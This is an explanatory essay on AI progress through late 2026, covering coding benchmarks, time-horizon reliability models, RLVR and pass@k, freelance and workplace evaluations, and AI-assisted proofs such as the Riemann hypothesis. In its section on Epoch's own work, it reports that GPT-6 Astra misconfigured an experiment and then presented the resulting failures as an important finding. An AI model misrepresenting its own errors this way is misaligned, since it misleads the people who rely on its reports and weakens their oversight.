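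Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks determine whether the model changed only what it needed to and whether its tests fail on the old code, as useful tests for a bug should. Another language model grades some aspects of style.

One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was correct, but if someone later sent warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer counted that as a reason to reject the change.

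In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% later that month, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Cognition's harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), followed in October. Its larger tasks require models to infer more, for example that a reported bug also exists in similar code nearby. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on this version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

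These scores understate how often a model meets the maintainers' essential requirements, because it can still lose credit for lesser faults. They should also be read with caution, because Cognition sells a coding agent and its results are hard for outsiders to check. It keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

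Eight models that scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 were spread across 28 points on version 2.0. One of them, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. Harder tasks alone could cause these changes, but they would also occur if some developers had tuned their models to the older kind of task.

### The November 2025 reports and thresholds

Many programmers remember a much more sudden change than the scores suggest. In January, Willison (2026) called November 2025 an inflection point, and Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, added an entry about it, *November Inflection* (2026), to his website. Both named Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5.2 until December. In later posts, Willison named GPT-5.1.

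Willison had used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, before then, but had needed to correct it too often for it to save much time. He recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that with Opus 4.5 the first result was usually right. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he writes that the agents went "from often-work to mostly-work". Fowler quotes another programmer, Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades.

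Yet Willison regards the models themselves as ordinary, incremental improvements. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), he argues that a model occasionally gets just good enough to do something that had not really worked before.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, while describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the result is wrong, the programmer loses another 20 minutes trying to repair it and then spends an hour doing the task by hand.

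| Agent's success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 60% | 52 minutes |
| 75% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 28 minutes |
| 97% | 22 minutes |

The time falls steadily, but at 50% a sensible programmer switches from never using the agent for this task to always using it. A small improvement can therefore change how someone works all day. The same calculation could explain why developers in METR's first trial lost time with models that were already impressive, and why later models probably helped them.

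Higher success rates also reduce the supervision an agent needs. At a 75% success rate, a person has to step in on one task in four, and at 95%, on one in twenty. Because the failure rate falls to a fifth, someone who can handle a fixed number of interruptions can oversee five times as many tasks.

Tasks and programmers have different thresholds, so we would not expect them all to cross in the same month. Fowler notes that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models. Many may have discovered several months of progress at once, which would have made the change seem more sudden. The METR trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether they still write code by hand.

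Willison has since added two more inflection points. In the summer of 2026, models such as Claude Fable 5 began to solve almost any problem if he gave them a clear goal and the right tools. In the autumn, models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that he enjoyed playing. One would expect several thresholds in a year if models were improving quickly across many tasks. But crossing a threshold shows only that a model has become good enough for something, which would also happen under steady progress, only later, so the November reports are poor evidence of a break in trend.

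### Easy to check, or a sign of general ability

One explanation for the gains is that code is unusually easy to check, so developers could use RLVR on it at large scale. Willison attributes the November models to a year of this training at OpenAI and Anthropic. The other explanation is that the models improved at general problem solving, which coding tests well. Fixing a bug requires understanding what someone wants, forming a theory of what went wrong and testing it, all of which are useful well beyond software.

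Kaliaperumal's comparison of two OpenAI models supports the first explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna came out 11 weeks after GPT-5.5 and is much cheaper. Luna did better on seven of ten tests of professional work and tool use, but worse on 14 of the 23 tests that OpenAI reported for both models. It was weaker mainly at academic knowledge, hard mathematics, images and recalling details from long texts, where it scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82%. Models can evidently improve at practical tasks without improving in these other areas. However, some of the difference may come from Luna being a smaller model, with less room to store facts. Luna's stronger results also included a test of health questions, not just coding.

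Epoch's finding of no speed-up on WeirdML, a programming test that developers had not targeted, is weak evidence for the same explanation.

Other results suggest that the gains were at least broad within software. The improvement in Sonnet 4.5's code quality went beyond what SWE-bench's tests reward. Fable 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, which depend partly on judgment about design. Kaliaperumal found that across 14 varied benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores averaged 97.6% of the best score on each. If developers had trained separate skills, one model would be less likely to come so close to the best on all of them. But the benchmarks came from OpenAI's launch material, and most large developers train for many of the same skills.

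The two explanations make different predictions about work that developers have not trained models for, such as running a negotiation or planning a study of a rare animal.

| | If training on checkable tasks drove the gains | If coding reflects general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fields without automatic checks | Little progress until developers find a way to score the work | Clear progress, perhaps some time after coding |
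| Timing | Each field jumps when developers start training for it | Most fields improve together |
| New tests in an old field | Scores well below those on familiar tests | Scores close to what other tests predict |
| More training on code alone | Little benefit elsewhere | Benefits in many other fields |

The last row would be the cleanest test, because a developer could train two copies of a model, give one of them extra practice on code and compare them on everything else. The first row is harder to judge from outside. FrontierCode already uses a language model to grade style, and a developer could use similar grades as a reward in training. Developers could then train for a field without automatic checks, and progress there would no longer favour either explanation.

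No program can directly check whether a game is fun, and in August 2026 the models Willison tried still made dull ones. He then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games more fun. It spent 12 hours playing and adjusting the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. The improvement could come from general ability extending to a new field or from training that Anthropic has not described. Willison does not know whether developers intended the related gains in 3D modelling or got them as a side effect of other work.

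The evidence favours the view that models became much more reliable at coding they could already do, through training on tasks whose results programs can check. Of these gains, the ability to notice and fix mistakes is the most likely to be useful outside coding, because any long task depends on it.

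## Long and open-ended tasks

Long tasks are hard for language models for three reasons. They have many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. Their goals are often vague, so no program can score the work and the model has to judge whether the result is good enough. They may also depend on knowledge a person picks up over weeks in a job. METR's time horizon mostly measures how well models handle many steps, because its tasks come with clear instructions, automatic scoring and little background to learn. So a model could have a horizon of many hours and still be unable to do much of what an employee does in a day.

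### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A single-step test would hardly distinguish the models in the bottom three rows, but the 99.9% model can handle tasks about ten times as long as the 99% model can, and the 99.99% model can handle tasks about ten times as long again. Horizons can therefore keep doubling while the gains per step shrink. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

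The figures in the table hold only if every mistake is permanent. If the 99% model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none of them would have the same chance.

By the end of 2024, models had become better at abandoning actions that didn't work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. That may be because o1 failed at harder tasks.

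### The half-life model and the 80% horizon

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple version of this idea fits METR's results fairly well. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive sample decays:

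success = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of completing all three. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents should reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%.

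The formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's 80% horizons are shorter than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that close enough to a third, given the noisy data, but Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons had doubled about every seven months, so their ratio had stayed roughly the same since 2019.

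Some later models have an even wider gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. For some 2026 models, the 80% horizon was less than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Ord wrote that essay in February 2026 to withdraw the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with an extra number, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

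success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which would mean the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. The table compares the two versions at the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% |
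| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| One third | 79% | 70% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than Ord first thought, and better on long ones. People have a k of about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks.

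Much useful work requires a 99% success rate, but none of these curves is a reliable guide to success rates that high. Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, though the two fit the data about equally well. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

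### What the gap means

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot show that an agent's failure rate really falls during a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. A real fall would be encouraging, since it would suggest that agents become more reliable as they work.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on the half of tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, close to METR's. The failure rate only seems to fall because most successes at longer lengths come from the tasks that suit the agent. Zhao shows that the curves are even compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task.

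Zhao notes that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed, a pattern the curves don't show. If the attempts were independent, only about 60% would. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks of about two hours were therefore not unusual.

The short 80% horizon probably reflects missing skills as well as careless mistakes. Users who learn which tasks a model can do will find it more reliable than they would expect from its 80% horizon. But retrying a failed task will help less than the half-life model predicts.

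The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also matters for forecasts. It equals about 2.3 doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, models become 80% reliable at a given task length about 16 months after they become 50% reliable. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about nine months. Forecasts of when models will do dependable work should allow for this delay, which is modest at 80% reliability but could be several years at 99%.

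### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether models get worse as a task goes on. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or prior knowledge.

Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% success rate per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could also do a single step almost perfectly.

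To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors they put into the record, the more accuracy dropped, and using a larger model did not solve this. A model that has learned to continue a text in the most likely way may continue a record full of errors with more errors.

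Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Leaving their earlier reasoning out of each turn's record may also have helped, by letting them start fresh. Removing old turns also helped models without reasoning, so at least part of the improvement may not depend on training.

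Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply and still get the right total at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, could do no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could do over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 2,000, so both would score almost 100% on a test of single steps.

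Reasoning thus suddenly improved models' ability to carry out many simple steps, and later reasoning models improved it further. But the models were given the plan, and a short computer program could have completed the task. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Length can still make easy steps harder, even for reasoning models. In four experiments, Zhao gave two open reasoning models short and long versions of problems and compared accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the long version every time. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of material the models had to read. Asking for more steps from the same lists had little effect on one model but a clearer effect on the other.

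### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also examined how agents cope with conditions closer to real work. They scored each of their longer tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 features it had, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes the agent cannot undo, and no way to check the answer. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

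Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Agents often could not tell whether their solution was right unless they had tests or a checking script. They also rarely looked for information they lacked. In one task, the instructions pointed to a document explaining how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the document only after getting an error.

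Models improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

This is evidence against the view that models improved only on tidy problems, but it covers a narrow range. Even the messiest of these tasks was much cleaner than writing a research paper. If the 8-point penalty stayed linear, a task with a score of 12 would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average task of the same length. For most tasks that rate would be below zero, so the penalty must stop being linear at some point, and METR had no tasks messy enough to find out where. The penalty may also be too high, because METR picked features that it expected to trouble the models of the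 time.

METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole product than when automatic checks do, as with the code changes that maintainers rejected.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do. Most of these projects can't be scored by a program, so judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which they consider its work at least as good. According to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the test has 240 projects in 23 fields.

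In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. According to the same comment, about 46% of failures involved work below a professional standard, and 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

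That rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that models stayed weak at long and open-ended work, but it doesn't show why they improved. Training on many similar projects, as Leech's view of the 2025 gains would suggest, could have produced the same rise. More than half of the projects still fell short, so a client could not yet hand one over without checking the result. Each project also has its own brief, so an agent needs little knowledge from earlier work for the same client.

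In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Fable 5.2 not appreciably better for everyday requests but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. This fits the large difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. We would expect this pattern from compounding, because two models that seem equally good in a short conversation can differ greatly over hundreds of steps.

### Newcomers' hours and insiders' hours

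METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks would take a capable newcomer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters, using a small set of issues from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than what the maintainers' times predicted. At these ratios, a two-hour horizon covers work that would take an insider only about 7 to 24 minutes.

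This may help explain why some OpenAI results look poor beside METR's. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents that fail at more than half of these tasks presumably fail at most of those that take days, so the "intern" can do such work but not dependably.

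The October figure implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, whereas in May METR had already estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The two estimates involve different models and tasks, and they also measure task length by the working time of different people. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project, work that takes them three hours might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, using METR's ratio. The two results could then be consistent, although that ratio comes from very few issues.

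The rise from 23% to 46% also implies fast growth. On a curve like METR's, where the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, it means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months. The estimate is rough because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If agents were taking on more complex tasks, as OpenAI had reported in September, the true improvement may have been larger.

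Agents were much better at some kinds of research work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An average of 46% is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular job, and a research project usually needs several kinds of work to go right.

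### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could leave the task to the model. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

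In November Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of overall ability.

Passing a whole task is harder than these averages suggest. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, that figure would be about 1%, and at 98% it would be 82%. The probabilities multiply, as they do for steps, so a model can improve for a long time before it passes any tasks and then start passing many within a short period. Real requirements are not independent, and models may have met mostly the easy ones.

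Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. The finding that no model passed any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, and it would have looked less absolute if the chart task had been included.

Many of the faults involved judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also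 preferred their own work to better work by people.

On one kind of task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. Similarly, in METR's tests on its own software, agents performed as the contractors' times predicted. Outsiders can do a well-described job without the knowledge of the organisation's priorities that an employee needs.

### The weaknesses that remained in late 2026

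By December 2026, the strongest models could often complete a simulated day of work. The ORGWorld test gives agents nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). But 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

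Models' weaknesses in carrying out a known plan shrank the most. GPT-4 often repeated failed actions, a problem that had mostly disappeared by o1. Reasoning models also stopped doing worse after their own earlier errors, at least in a simple test by Sinha and colleagues. Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that models got better at handling vague goals too, but the best model still failed on most projects.

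Models remained much less dependable than their 50% horizons suggest, and they lacked the background knowledge of an experienced employee. They also judged their own work poorly when no test could reveal their mistakes. This limits the gains from better error correction, because an agent that mistakes a faulty experiment for a discovery will not fix it.

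## Problems unlike the training data

If language models improved only at the kinds of work their developers trained them for, newer models should still fail at very different problems, but they should have improved on those too if RLVR made them better at solving problems in general. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether RLVR taught models anything new even in mathematics, one of the subjects where developers used it most.

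### What RLVR adds

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining but not RLVR. It can sometimes solve a hard problem if it gets many attempts, so RLVR might only help it find on the first try what it could already have found on the fiftieth. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p:

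pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers do not know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten, 56 include no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

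The measure shows how reliable a model is when it gets one attempt per problem, and how many problems it can solve at all when it gets hundreds. One can rise while the other falls. In the invented example below, a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time and never solves the hard one.

| Average over both problems | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
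|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RLVR could plausibly have this effect. With 16 attempts per problem, there is a 72% chance that the base model would fail the hard problem every time, and then it would learn nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, the easy problem would keep changing the model's weights.

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. The base models were also fairly likely to write the same solutions as the trained models. If this held for RLVR in general,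 its benefits would run out once a model reliably solved every problem its base model could solve, as the one-time-gain reading predicts.

One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By this measure, the RLVR-trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed. But guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning when they checked some solutions by hand, and they saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess rarely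 passes the tests.

Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests there was little or no gain when the models were allowed many attempts at each problem.

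This shows that longer training can extend what a model does in practice, but not that the model lacked the ability before. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills. They taught a model string operations with meaningless names, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. For example, if one operation reverses a string and another doubles each letter, combining them turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". The model learned to combine operations in pairs it had not practised and in longer chains than any in its training. Training the model to imitate correct answers from the same data did not teach it to do this. This is the clearest evidence that RLVR can teach a new skill, but the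 tasks are much simpler than real mathematics.

The results are compatible. Short RLVR runs on familiar problems seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs, or runs on problems that require combining skills, can add new ones.

Even the pessimistic result would leave room for a lot of progress. *AI in 2025* comments that even if RLVR only brings out what pretraining put in, this "isn't saying much." Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any experiment to detect. If RLVR raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. It can now prove something it would never have proved before, even though it has gained no new ability by the strict definition.

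### Research mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Leech saw only new uses of known techniques in the AI mathematics of 2025, and noted that it usually took "hundreds of bits of human steering". A bit is roughly one yes-or-no decision about what to try.

Within a year, models had produced results that are much harder to describe this way. Several concern the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If they do, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as they can be.

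In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee with no training in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of about 42%.

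Mathematicians then condensed and checked the argument, but they did not steer the search. That is far fewer than hundreds of bits. The result still built on earlier work, and Anthropic describes it as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Credit for the ideas is harder to assign. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for rougher forces, and Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year extending it with AI. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent.

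On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that still implies most of its consequences. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof required no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

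The same release included faster algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that they take very slightly fewer than n log n steps for an input of size n. Researchers had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that on 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n × √(log n) operations, and no fewer, in the standard linear-circuit model. If n is a million, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, but constant factors could cancel that advantage in practice.

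The faster multiplication algorithms suggest that the model did more than repeat the views in its training data. They do not by themselves show that it invented new methods, because familiar methods can produce surprising results.

### Who contributed what to the Riemann proof

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. There is no conventional paper yet, so the best evidence of who did what is Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

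The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points a curve can have by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each point (a multiplicity of ten), there can be at most ten points.

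Multiplicity is hard to reproduce with whole numbers because mathematicians usually check for it by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof imitates it with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, so a count up to 10,000 would use about 100.

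| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Earlier mathematicians | Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and many published theorems |
| OpenAI | A result from 6 October related to Stepanov's argument, where Alpöge's timeline begins |
| Alpöge | Combining two ideas from a simpler setting and finding the right setting for the real problem |
| Claude | The length of the chain, and dozens of other steps that surprised Alpöge |
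| Alpöge and Claude | A version of the proof that a computer can check |

Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he knew relatively little about the more advanced symmetric functions in the later steps, so Claude did more than fill in details of a plan he already had. But the direction came from an expert who had been preparing for this problem since he was a student.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, stresses that human guidance. He thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone, and he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

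He wrote this two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone could have studied the argument. Alpöge does describe some of the ideas in the simpler setting as new, but does not say whether he or Claude came up with them.

Most of the proof's length was evidently unnecessary, so it is weaker evidence for the comparison with brute force than it first seemed. The original ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent as long.

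The proof's correctness does not depend on anyone understanding it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the original passed every check, including one by an independently written program, and that the result uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Explaining the proof is taking longer, and Rubinstein's 265-page working guide still lacks full written proofs for thirteen of the steps behind the proof's main inequality. Until mathematicians finish that work, they cannot say with confidence whether the proof contains a new concept or only a very unusual combination of old ones.

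### Whether "in-distribution" still rules anything out

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis clearly took more generalisation than the strict sense of "in-distribution" allows. It is probably still in-distribution in Leech's broader sense, but that sense covers most mathematics.

Some mathematicians had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require more than it did. In March 2026, Terence Tao said it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035.

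The broad account is consistent with these results only because it doesn't specify which combinations of known ideas were out of reach. Benson-Tilsen's "missing update" is a better defence, since the proof may show that the Riemann hypothesis needed less originality than people thought, but anyone can say that about any problem after a model has solved it.

The account is testable only if its proponents make predictions in advance. They could predict, as Benson-Tilsen has, that models will not introduce concepts that mathematicians go on to study for their own sake. None of the results above clearly contradicts that prediction, and it could take years to find out which of the models' ideas other people adopt.

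A cleaner test would use an idea that already exists. Developers could train a model only on text written before Stepanov published his argument in 1969, give it RLVR on other problems, and see whether it finds the argument. If the in-distribution account is right, the model should fail even with a great many attempts. But there is much less text from before 1969, so the model might fail simply because it is weak.

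The August result is evidence against Leech's remark about human steering, though the November proof fits it better. Together, the two results suggest that human guidance still helps with the hardest problems but is no longer necessary for a substantial new result.

Marcus makes a different claim, that these methods work mainly where a computer can check the answer. The mathematical results cannot refute it, because Lean checked them. Gusev and Bernal Neira provide a little evidence from other fields. They gave coding agents a topic in areas such as optimisation and thermodynamics, supplied no scientific ideas, and got back research notes, draft papers and proofs. They had checked only part of this work, and found no major scientific error in that part. However, most of the work was theoretical, and they compare much of it to the small advances that make up most of a scientist's output.

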